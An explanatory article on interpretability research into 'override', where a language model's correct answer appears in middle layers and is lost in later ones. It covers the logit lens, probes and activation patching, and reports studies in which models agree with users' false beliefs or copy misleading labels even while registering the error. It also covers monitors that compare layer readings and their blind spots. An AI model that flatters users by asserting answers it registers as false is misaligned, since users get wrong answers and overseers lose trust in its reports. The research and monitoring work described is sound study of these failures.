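# Correct answers that appear in a language model's middle layers and are lost in later ones

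## How a model's answer can be read before the last layer

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes its output in a fixed series of steps called layers. Researchers can read a provisional answer from the model's internal state after each layer. In some settings, this answer is correct in the middle layers, but later layers replace it with a wrong one, which the model outputs. This pattern is called override for short. The best-known case involves misleading worked examples in the prompt, such as film reviews with every positive review labeled "negative" and every negative one labeled "positive".

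Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjectured in *Overthinking the Truth* that a model given such a prompt "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. If so, override would be a small, measurable case of a system asserting something other than what it believes. Other explanations don't require hidden knowledge, and choosing between the explanations depends a good deal on how the readings work.

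This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Its methods need full access to a model's internal states, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### From text to logits

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

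A layer does not rewrite the vector from scratch. It computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was there before. The running total is the residual stream, and every token position has its own. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(output of attention heads)} + \text{(output of MLP block)}$$

The last vector is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers added to it, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

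Attention heads are one of two kinds of component that write to the stream. They bring information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes weights over only that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current stream. Some heads, called induction heads, do a simple kind of copying. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head puts its weight on C, the token that followed the earlier B, and raises the score of C. These heads matter for override because worked examples in a prompt contain a lot of material to copy.

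An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a nonlinear function and adding the result back to the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

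After the last layer the model normalises the final vector, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities as they were. With two candidate answers, and a lead of $d$ logits for the correct one, the formula reduces to

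$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The difference between two answers' logits equals the log-odds between them, which is why *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) treats it as a meaningful measure of a model's confidence in one answer over the other.

The model predicts the next token at every position, but its answer to a question comes from the last position. If the answer is longer than one token, the model appends the token it chose to the input and runs all the layers again.

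### The logit lens

In ordinary use the unembedding meets only the final vector. A blogger who writes under the name nostalgebraist tried it on the earlier ones, and described the results in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method became known as the logit lens. In the notation of Halawi and colleagues, the model's real output and the lens reading at layer $\ell$ are

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_L) \qquad\qquad \text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

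where $W_U$ is the unembedding, LayerNorm is the model's own final normalisation and $L$ is the last layer. The only change is the vector that goes in.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the exact meaning of a reading in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all updates from later layers, and setting that sum to zero gives the logit lens. A reading at layer 16 is thus the output the model would give if every later layer added nothing. *What do your logits know?*, a 2026 paper that compares how much information different internal states hold, calls such scores "pseudo-logits".

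The sequence of readings from the first layer to the last is called the layer trajectory. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that trajectories tend to start with nonsense or shallow guesses of the right part of speech, then settle on something close to the final output well before the last layer. One test text was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an intermediate reading was "million" and the final output was a comma, but the real text has "billion". So it is fairly common for later layers to replace an earlier top guess, and that guess may have been wrong.

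A model could in principle rotate its vectors into new coordinates at every layer and still compute the same outputs, in which case the lens would give no sensible readings before the last layer. *interpreting GPT* offers a plausible explanation of why models don't do this. Each layer adds to a running total, which makes it easier to keep the same coordinates than to change them, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. This does not account for everything in GPT-2, where the input token becomes nearly unrecognisable in the lens's readings after a single layer.

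That last observation matters for override because it means a model can hold information the lens does not pick up. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's readings until the very last layers. The model must have kept some trace of the word to copy it. So a late change in the readings may come from information that was in the model throughout, at another position or in another form.

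Researchers can also take readings more than once per layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies models that count the letters in a word, takes one reading before a layer's attention heads and another before its MLP block. A fall in the correct answer's standing between readings then points to either the attention heads or the MLP block.

### Tuned lenses and probes

On some models the logit lens gives poor readings, because vectors in the middle layers are not in the form that the unembedding expects. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct for this. It inserts one learned map per layer in front of the logit lens:

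$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. The vector $b_\ell$ corrects for the assumption that later layers add nothing, since they may add much the same thing on every input. Together they form an affine map.

To train the lens, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and run it on ordinary text, mostly a held-out portion of the kind of text it was first trained on. At each layer they adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution over next tokens and the model's final one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and training takes only 250 steps.

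The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's own final output, with no information about which answers are true. Belrose and colleagues point out that its training therefore does not reward learning anything beyond what the model has learned. On a misleading prompt, the lens's reading therefore estimates the output that a state of this kind leads to on ordinary text. If the model's final output is different, the later layers have contributed something on this prompt that the lens's average correction does not capture.

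Unlike both lenses, a probe learns from right answers that a person supplies. To build one for truth, a researcher might collect several thousand statements, mark each as true or false, run the model on them, save the state at some middle layer, and train a small classifier to predict the marks from the saved states. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies the state by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. A probe doesn't use the unembedding, so it can find information that the model stores in a form that doesn't resemble an output word. It might detect something like the "plasma" trace in GPT-2.

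A probe may detect a property that the model does not use or that its state does not encode, and Barez and colleagues list the ways this can happen. A state can hold leftover information that no later layer uses. The classifier can rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A flexible enough classifier can also score well by exploiting noise. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real one. Another is to delete from the state the direction that the probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was probably using the deleted information, unless the deletion also damaged something else. If it does not, the test is inconclusive, since the model may hold a second copy of the information.

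### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a 32-layer model is given a prompt with several mislabelled examples, followed by a question with two possible answers. Layers 1 to 16 give the correct answer a logit of 7.0 and the wrong one a logit of 4.0. Attention heads in the later layers then copy the wrong label from the examples, which adds 4.5 to the wrong answer's logit. If nothing else in those layers changes either score, the wrong answer ends with the higher logit, 8.5 against 7.0.

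| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Lead of the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading after layer 16 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Added by late heads | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 | |
| Output after layer 32 | 7.0 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probabilities follow from the two-answer formula, with $d = 3.0$ and then $d = -1.5$. They compare only the two answers. In a real model, tens of thousands of other tokens also compete, so one answer can have a probability of 0.95 against the other even when neither ranks near the top.

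In this example, the correct answer's score never falls. The late heads raise the wrong answer's score above it. If they had instead taken 4.5 away from the correct answer, the scores would end at 2.5 against 4.0, with the same lead of −1.5 and the same probability of 0.18. The trajectory of leads or probabilities looks identical in the two cases, so telling copying of a wrong answer from suppression of a right one requires looking at what individual components write.

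The example ignores normalisation. Real models rescale the whole stream before the unembedding, so an update's effect on the logits depends on how large the stream is by then. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input the rescaling is close to multiplication by a single number, which is why researchers often leave it out when they add up contributions. Because of the rescaling, a lead of 3.0 at layer 16 is not strictly the same quantity as a lead of 3.0 at layer 30.

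### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's output and letting the rest of the model run as usual. The crudest version replaces the output with zeros. A logit lens reading is in effect an extreme case of this, with every later layer set to zero at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average output over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. In the invented example, ablating the late heads would bring the lead back to 3.0 and restore the correct answer.

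In a real model, when one head is removed, backup heads that normally do little may take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the missing effect. At that rate, the lead in the invented example would rise only from −1.5 to −0.15. The model would still answer wrongly, and someone who counted only right and wrong answers would mistakenly conclude that the heads had little to do with the error.

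Activation patching replaces an internal state instead of removing it. The experimenter saves the model's states on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one state with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Features the prompts share, such as their language and the request for a location, stay constant. For studying override, the natural pair of prompts is the same question after correct examples and after false ones. Copying a state from the correct-examples run into the false-examples run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original state was necessary for the right answer. The two tests can disagree because, when two components each suffice for the right answer, corrupting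 only one leaves the answer unchanged.

A demonstration in *PatchLens* illustrates what patching adds to a lens reading. The logit lens, applied to the model's layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When a user copies that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's prediction changes from Rome to Paris, even though the lens ranked the country above the city.

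Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference in logits between two answers rather than the probability of one, partly because the difference can detect components that work against the right answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same advice. If the correct answer already trails by 6 logits, for example, its probability is about 0.0025. A component that takes away 3 more logits lowers the probability to about 0.0001, a change that hardly shows on a chart, while the difference in logits changes by the full 3. Override is a claim about such components, and studies that report only probabilities may miss some of them.

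### Overthinking, belief and assertion

Early work called the pattern "overthinking". Halawi and colleagues took the word from research by Kaya and colleagues (2018) on networks that stop before their last layer, mostly to save time. They used it for cases in which stopping early also makes answers more accurate, which they found when the prompt contained false examples. The word now mostly refers to models that write far more reasoning than a problem needs before they answer. A search for "overthinking" turns up both this sense and the older one, which concerns the layers behind a single token rather than the number of tokens.

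The post that introduced the logit lens describes what GPT "believes" after each step, with the word in quotation marks. Belrose and colleagues object to one literal reading of this, because the lens systematically favours some words over others. Its readings therefore drift in a partly predictable direction from layer to layer, which a rational agent's beliefs should not do.

In a modest sense, a model can be said to believe information that it relies on across tasks, and to assert what it outputs as true. A model that believes whales are mammals will use that information when someone asks directly, when someone asks whether whales nurse their young, and when it corrects a school essay about whales. Belief in this sense doesn't require consciousness, but establishing it takes more than one reading at one layer. A correct lens reading shows what answer the model would have given if its computation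 had stopped at that layer, and an accurate probe shows that a classifier can decode a property, but neither shows that the model uses the information anywhere else.

In a workshop for philosophy students, held by Lincroft and colleagues as part of the research behind *PatchLens*, one student gave Llama-3.1-8B the series "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The intermediate rankings are not enough to show that the model believes women on aircraft are stewardesses and hides this in its output. Similarly, when a correct answer appears in the middle layers and the model outputs something else, this is not enough to show that the model believes the correct answer.

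It can also be hard to tell whether a model is asserting its final answer. A model that has read ten mislabelled reviews and gives the eleventh a wrong label may be presenting the label as true, or it may be continuing a list whose rule it has picked up, as a person would in a game. Whether an override shows a model asserting something it doesn't believe therefore depends on whether the model relies on the answer that leads midway and whether it presents its final answer as true.

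## Three explanations of a correct answer that disappears

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which element has two protons, and the user adds, "I believe the answer is hydrogen." The model answers helium without the remark and hydrogen with it. On the override view, the model works out that the answer is helium, and later components replace it. On the redirected-retrieval view, the remark changes which answer the model retrieves, so it retrieves hydrogen and never has helium. On the ordinary-processing view, an answer read from the middle layers is provisional, and late layers routinely revise provisional answers, sometimes correcting them and sometimes introducing errors.

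The word "override" refers both to a pattern in the readings, where the correct answer leads in the middle layers and then loses, and to one explanation of that pattern. Someone can accept that the pattern sometimes occurs without accepting that explanation.

### The override view

A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so whatever lets a model classify film reviews correctly with no examples is still there when the prompt contains wrong examples. Halawi and colleagues base their conjecture on this kind of observation. They suggest that the model imitates too much, picking up the user's mistakes along with the task the user wants done. They compare this to a coding model that writes flawed code when prompted with an inexperienced programmer's flawed code.

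The heads that copy false labels respond to complex features of the earlier examples, such as whether a label is correct. Halawi and colleagues suspect that the model computes these features only around the critical layer, which would explain why the imitation comes late. By then the model may already have classified the new review. They consider a correct lens reading stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because the lens reads along directions that the model uses to produce its output. *In-Context Fixation* (2026), which covers misleading labels in Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia, adopts the same account and calls it "encode-then-override".

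In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the view to sycophancy, which they attribute to a "structural override of learned knowledge" in the deeper layers. They infer that the model has this knowledge from its accuracy when the user states no opinion. But they note that once the user states an opinion, the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer.

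The two statements are compatible because "knowledge" can mean two things. A model has standing knowledge of an answer if it gives that answer when nothing interferes. It has active knowledge if it has computed the answer in the current run. Someone who knows the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" in a hurry without thinking of Canberra. A wrong output contradicts something the model computed in the same run only if the model had active knowledge of the answer, and the strict override view is a claim about active knowledge.

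Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, defends a version in which the model detects that the user's belief is false but need not represent the correct answer, just as a person can know that Sydney isn't Australia's capital without remembering that Canberra is. In this version, which Pandey calls "registered-but-overridden", the attention heads that respond to any false statement also respond to the user's false belief, but later components produce agreement anyway. The alternative is "blind agreement", in which the model has learned to please the user and does not distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. Pandey argues for "registered-but-overridden" in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and calls sycophancy "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap". Because this version doesn't require the model to represent the correct answer,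 it could be true even in a run where no lens reading favours that answer.

The same question comes up outside sycophancy. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies models that correct a false claim when it stands alone but let it pass inside a routine task. It examines whether they fail to recognise the error in the task or recognise it and don't correct it.

### The redirected-retrieval view

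In a multiple-choice prompt, "helium" and "hydrogen" are both in the text, so to answer, the model has to bring information from one of those positions to the last position. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into two steps. In opinion registration, attention heads write the user's opinion into the residual stream at the last position, in a form the logit lens cannot detect. In answer retrieval, several layers later, other heads write a candidate answer there in a form that lines up with the unembedding, and the lens begins to show it.

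Chen and colleagues argue, based on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that the registered opinion biases the retrieval. On this account, the heads that would have retrieved helium do the same job but retrieve hydrogen instead, so the correct answer is never retrieved. A lens would show no answer in the early layers and then the wrong answer.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, give a more detailed version for prompts in which a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. They trace the error to a few mid-layer "decision heads", which copy whichever option they attend to. A head's attention weights come from a softmax over scores, one for each position. For these heads, Sun and colleagues approximate the score of option $j$ as

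$$\text{score}_j \approx c \, (v \cdot h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the residual stream at that option's position, $v$ is a fixed direction, and $c$ is a positive number that is the same for every option in the prompt. The option with the largest $v \cdot h_j$ therefore gets the most attention. Heads in shallower layers read keywords in the persuasive passage and change this quantity, which Sun and colleagues call the option-routing feature.

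In an example with invented numbers, $c$ is 2 and the feature is 1.5 for helium and 0.5 for hydrogen. The scores are 3 and 1, and the head puts 88% of its weight on helium, counting only these two options. If a persuasive passage raises hydrogen's feature to 2.0, the scores become 3 and 4, and helium's share drops to 27%. The passage changes nothing at helium's position, and no component writes "helium" at the last position before the head copies "hydrogen" there.

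Sun and colleagues also say that persuasion "overrides" factual knowledge, but they mean the knowledge the model shows when it answers the same question without the passage. Their account does not require the model to lose the factual information altogether. They trained classifiers on the input to the decision heads and found that the correct option and the persuasive passage's option remain distinguishable there. The heads therefore receive information that marks the correct option but do not use it.

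Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make a broader case that fits this view. Changing an answer after reading a textbook passage is useful, and they argue that sycophancy is the same process giving too much weight to a user's unsupported remark. If they are right, "hydrogen" is the model's revised answer, and we need not suppose that it still believes the answer is helium and says hydrogen to win approval.

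Chen and colleagues describe one exception. If the user writes only "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, the model has no rival option to retrieve. They report that a different set of heads then suppresses the model's original answer. This is closer to the override view, although the model stated the correct answer earlier in the conversation.

### The ordinary-processing view

Some researchers describe a transformer as a machine for improving guesses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) sets this out as the "iterative inference hypothesis": many components take the incoming residual stream as a guess at the final output and reduce the error between that guess and the true next token. If a layer adds a small update $\Delta$ to the stream $h$, the effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the number that training tries to make small, is approximately

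$$\mathcal{L}(h + \Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \Delta \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}(h)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When the last term is negative, the update moves the stream towards a better prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that the term was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer of the network they tested.

The training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of a text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that texts tend to be true. When a prompt contains ten mislabelled reviews, another wrong label is a good prediction. A late layer that replaces the correct label with the wrong one may therefore be doing what training rewarded, with no dishonesty involved.

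Late layers also do work that has little to do with any particular answer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that processing ends with "residual sharpening", in which the last layer removes features that are no longer useful and only add noise to the prediction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes MLP blocks as tuning the prediction from layer to layer. When a block changes the leading token, the new one is rarely the token that the block itself ranks highest. So a token can lose its lead even if no component promoted a specific rival.

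On this view, reversals should occur everywhere, and its supporters can point to several kinds. *LayerSkip* (2024), a paper about making models faster by stopping early, gives an example from ordinary text. The model favoured the word "range" from layer 7, dropped it between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to it. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) reports that in models that describe images, the leading token can change late in both correct and incorrect outputs. A late reversal can also be what the user asked for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds that when a prompt forbids a word and the model complies, the word's probability rises until about layer 25 of 28 and then falls.

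*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), an older paper on overthinking by Kaya and colleagues, uses the term "destructive effect" for a correct internal prediction that ends in a wrong final one. Its networks classified images, so there was no user to agree with and there were no false examples to copy.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Does the correct answer lead before it is lost? | Where does an intervention restore it? | Does the pattern appear in ordinary errors? | Does it mark deliberate falsehood? |
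|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Yes, more often than lucky drafts would explain. Pandey's version needs only a signal that something is wrong. | In late layers, by removing what replaces the answer or by stopping before it acts | Seldom, since the prompt supplies the reason for the replacement | Possibly, but only with separate evidence of an aim |
| Redirected retrieval | No. The answers stay roughly level until the wrong one rises. | Before or during retrieval, by removing the misleading signal or redirecting the heads | No, since there is no correct lead to lose | No |
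| Ordinary processing | Sometimes, when a draft happens to be right | Nowhere in particular. Stopping early repairs some answers and spoils others. | Yes, and wrong drafts also turn into right answers | No |

A correct answer can lead in the middle layers by luck, with no knowledge behind it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B somewhat favour option A on multiple-choice questions. In an extreme hypothetical case, the middle layers always favour A, the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, and the final answer is wrong 40% of the time whatever the correct letter. The middle layers then favour the correct answer on 25% of questions, and the later layers lose it on 10%. One in four wrong answers would look like an override, even though the middle layers had worked out nothing. Evidence for the override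 explanation has to exceed a baseline of this kind.

The hypothetical 32-layer model from the previous section illustrates the second column. There, removing the late heads restored the correct answer's lead of 3.0 logits. Suppose instead that retrieval was redirected, so that the two answers were tied at layer 16 and the same heads added 4.5 logits to the wrong one. Removing the heads would now leave the answers tied. Removing the misleading signal earlier in the model would let the heads add their 4.5 logits to the correct answer, giving it a probability of 0.99 in a two-way choice with the wrong one.

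Patching in late layers is less useful for telling the explanations apart. If a researcher copies the last position's state from a run without the misleading prompt into one of the final layers of a run with it, the copied state already contains the correct answer, so the output will improve whichever explanation is true. The earliest layer at which patching works is more informative, especially if it comes before any answer is visible to the lens.

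Ordinary errors don't separate the views as cleanly as the table may suggest. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* describes late components that suppress correct information in letter counting, even though the prompt contains nothing misleading. A defender of the override view could accept this as a real case of an answer formed and then lost. The case would still weaken any inference from this pattern to dishonesty, because the model has no apparent reason to mislead anyone about the number of letters in a word.

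A deliberate falsehood requires that the model has the right answer, or at least registers the error, in the same run, and that the wrong output serves some aim, such as the user's approval. The override view covers only the first requirement. When an attention head copies false labels from a prompt, the wrong output need not serve any aim. Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true from false assertions, and explicitly makes no claim about intent. One way to look for an aim is to vary who will see the answer. Shapira and colleagues did this with four frontier models, and it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

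The three explanations may each be right for different prompts, even in a single model. False examples, a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" give a model different information and may not affect it in the same way.

### Repair and monitoring

If the override view is right, the correct answer is already in the middle layers, and an engineer could recover it by stopping the model early or removing a few copying heads. Monitoring would also be fairly simple, since a program could compare the middle-layer answer with the output and flag disagreements.

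Pandey's version suggests monitoring the error signal instead, which Pandey found still present after training had made models much less sycophantic. Training that reduces sycophancy but leaves the underlying mechanism in place may therefore fail on prompts that bring the sycophancy back. Pandey does not consider the signal ready for use in a monitor. Probes trained on sycophancy and tested on factual falsehoods scored 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on the smallest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Pandey estimates that a deployed monitor would need roughly 0.9 with few false alarms.

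Neither stopping early nor comparing layers helps if retrieval was redirected. Stopping before retrieval gives a guess, and the comparison finds no earlier answer to disagree with, so the monitor does not flag the error when the model confidently outputs hydrogen. The repair has to make the model retrieve again. Chen and colleagues remove the early heads that carry the opinion. Sun and colleagues train a small correction that changes where the decision heads attend. Across four models, this correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved 95% to 96% of the decisions that were correct without persuasion. On a second task, in which an inserted instruction pushed the model to prefer one web source, it preserved only 68% to 82% of the decisions made without the instruction.

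Redirecting the model's attention helps only if the model still has the relevant information earlier in its computation. The correction also requires training examples with known correct answers. For monitoring, the simplest check may be to ask the question again without the user's opinion and compare the two answers.

Shapira and colleagues note that such repairs may also make models worse at taking in good information. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong.

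If late reversals are ordinary, they are a poor sign that an answer is wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) proposes a detector that computes how next-token probabilities change from each layer to the next, and treats a sharp turn in the direction of change as a sign that the model is about to output something false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and such turns occur in 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The detector would flag 60 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so about four in five flagged answers would be right.

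## Misleading examples in the prompt: is the correct answer formed and then lost?

The override explanation comes from an experiment on text classification. Halawi and colleagues wrote prompts containing up to 40 demonstrations, each a text with its label, followed by a new text for the model to label. In the control version every label was correct. In the misleading version they shifted the labels by one class, so a prompt might label every plant "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". They then applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the two versions.

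The researchers used 14 public datasets. The tasks include deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is hateful, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and which section of a newspaper a story belongs in. In an additional toy dataset, Unnatural, the task is to name the category of words such as "onions" and "hockey". The 11 models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B, versions of these three trained further to follow instructions, four sizes of Pythia, and Llama-2-7B. All of them date from 2023 or earlier. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts.

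With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct. The model could have been copying the wrong labels or merely confused. To find out which, Halawi and colleagues used tasks with more than two labels and counted how often GPT-J chose the particular wrong label implied by the demonstrations. The rate rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and had doubled by the fortieth, which suggests copying.

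### Calibrated accuracy

Language models often favour one label whatever the input. To correct for this, Halawi and colleagues report calibrated accuracy. On a task with two labels, a reading counts as correct if the probability of the correct label is above that label's median across the dataset.

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 on two good reviews, and 0.7 and 0.6 on two bad ones. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, because it predicts "positive" every time. Calibrated accuracy uses the median of these probabilities, 0.75, as the threshold. The good reviews are above it and the bad ones are below, so the calibrated accuracy is 100%. On a task with $k$ labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile. With four labels, the correct label's probability has to be in the top quarter of the values that this label receives across the dataset.

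Calibrated accuracy measures well whether a layer's reading carries information about the right answer. But in the example, "positive" is ahead on both bad reviews, and calibrated accuracy still counts both as correct. It can therefore fall between the middle and last layers even if the correct label was never ahead of the wrong one, while override in the strict sense requires the correct label to have been ahead. Halawi and colleagues also plotted GPT-J's accuracy without calibration. The early readings were much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, but accuracy still declined in the late layers on most datasets.

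### Where the two prompts diverge

In the early layers, the readings were about equally accurate after correct and false demonstrations. Their accuracy diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It was around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After the critical layer, accuracy tended to keep rising if the demonstrations were correct and to fall if they were false.

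If the later layers cause the model to lose the correct answer, removing them should improve accuracy. The table gives the average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets, in percent, for the full model and for a version without the late layers.

| Model | Layers kept | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, cut | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
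| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2.1. GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points from early exit after permuted labels is far larger than that, and it loses only 1.5 points after correct labels. The other two gains are much less certain, since GPT2-XL's is a little over one standard error and GPT-NeoX's is less than half of one. Choosing the cut after seeing the results also tends to make early exit look better than it is.

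The results are more consistent when counted by task than when averaged. With a cut chosen for each model, the shortened model did better than the full one after false demonstrations on at least 11 of 16 tasks in all 11 models, and on all 16 in Llama-2-7B. The 16 tasks are the 14 datasets, the toy one and a variant of the film-review dataset. Halawi and colleagues found no sign that model size or instruction training made a difference. They also rule out undertraining as the cause, because Llama-2-7B had much more training data for its size than the older models.

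The datasets have between two and 14 classes, so random guessing would score roughly 37% on average. When the labels in the demonstrations are permuted, GPT-J's final answers are about as accurate as guessing, but its layer-16 readings are about ten points better, so luck alone does not explain the difference. With correct demonstrations, however, the readings at the same layer score 64.0%. The gap between the two kinds of prompt is already 16 points at layer 16, compared with 28 points in the final answers, so much of the harm occurs before the layers that early exit removes.

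These averages give only a minimum for how often override happens on individual prompts. A net fall of 10.3 points means that the late layers turned a correct reading into a wrong answer on at least 10.3% of prompts, or about one in six of GPT-J's wrong answers. The true share is higher if the late layers also corrected some wrong readings, but the averages don't show by how much.

The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tested GPT-J on the film-review dataset SST-2 with 15 prompt formats, which differ in details such as how they introduce the review. After false demonstrations, accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them. Four showed no such pattern, and one gave poor accuracy even after correct demonstrations.

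### False induction heads

Cutting a whole layer removes both its attention heads and its MLP block, so Halawi and colleagues removed each separately to see which causes the late decline. In GPT-J, removing only the late heads raised accuracy after permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, nearly as much as removing the whole layers, while removing only the late MLP blocks raised it to 38.0%. In GPT2-XL, removing only the heads gave 46.1%, slightly more than removing the whole layers. In GPT-NeoX, it gave 44.4%, slightly less than the full model's 45.2%. The evidence that late heads cause the decline is therefore strong in GPT-J, weaker in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX.

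Before an ordinary induction head copies anything, it finds an earlier match for the current text, a step that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls prefix matching. Halawi and colleagues hypothesised that some late heads do something similar with categories instead of exact words, and they then looked for such heads. In a prompt that labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and ends with "beet", one of these heads, which they call false induction heads, would attend to the three "sport" labels and raise the score of "sport".

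To find these heads, they gave each head $h$ a prefix-matching score. If $x$ is the new input, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the text and label of demonstration $i$, and $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention weight that the head puts on that label, then

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{\#\text{labels} - 1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

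The first sum runs over demonstrations whose true class is the same as that of $x$, and the second over all the others. Suppose there are three classes, $x$ is a vegetable, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 0.1 on all the other labels combined. Its score is $0.6 - 0.1/2 = 0.55$. A head that puts 0.3 on the labels after the texts of each class scores $0.3 - 0.6/2 = 0$, because it attends to labels without regard to class. In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the layers where the accuracy gap appears.

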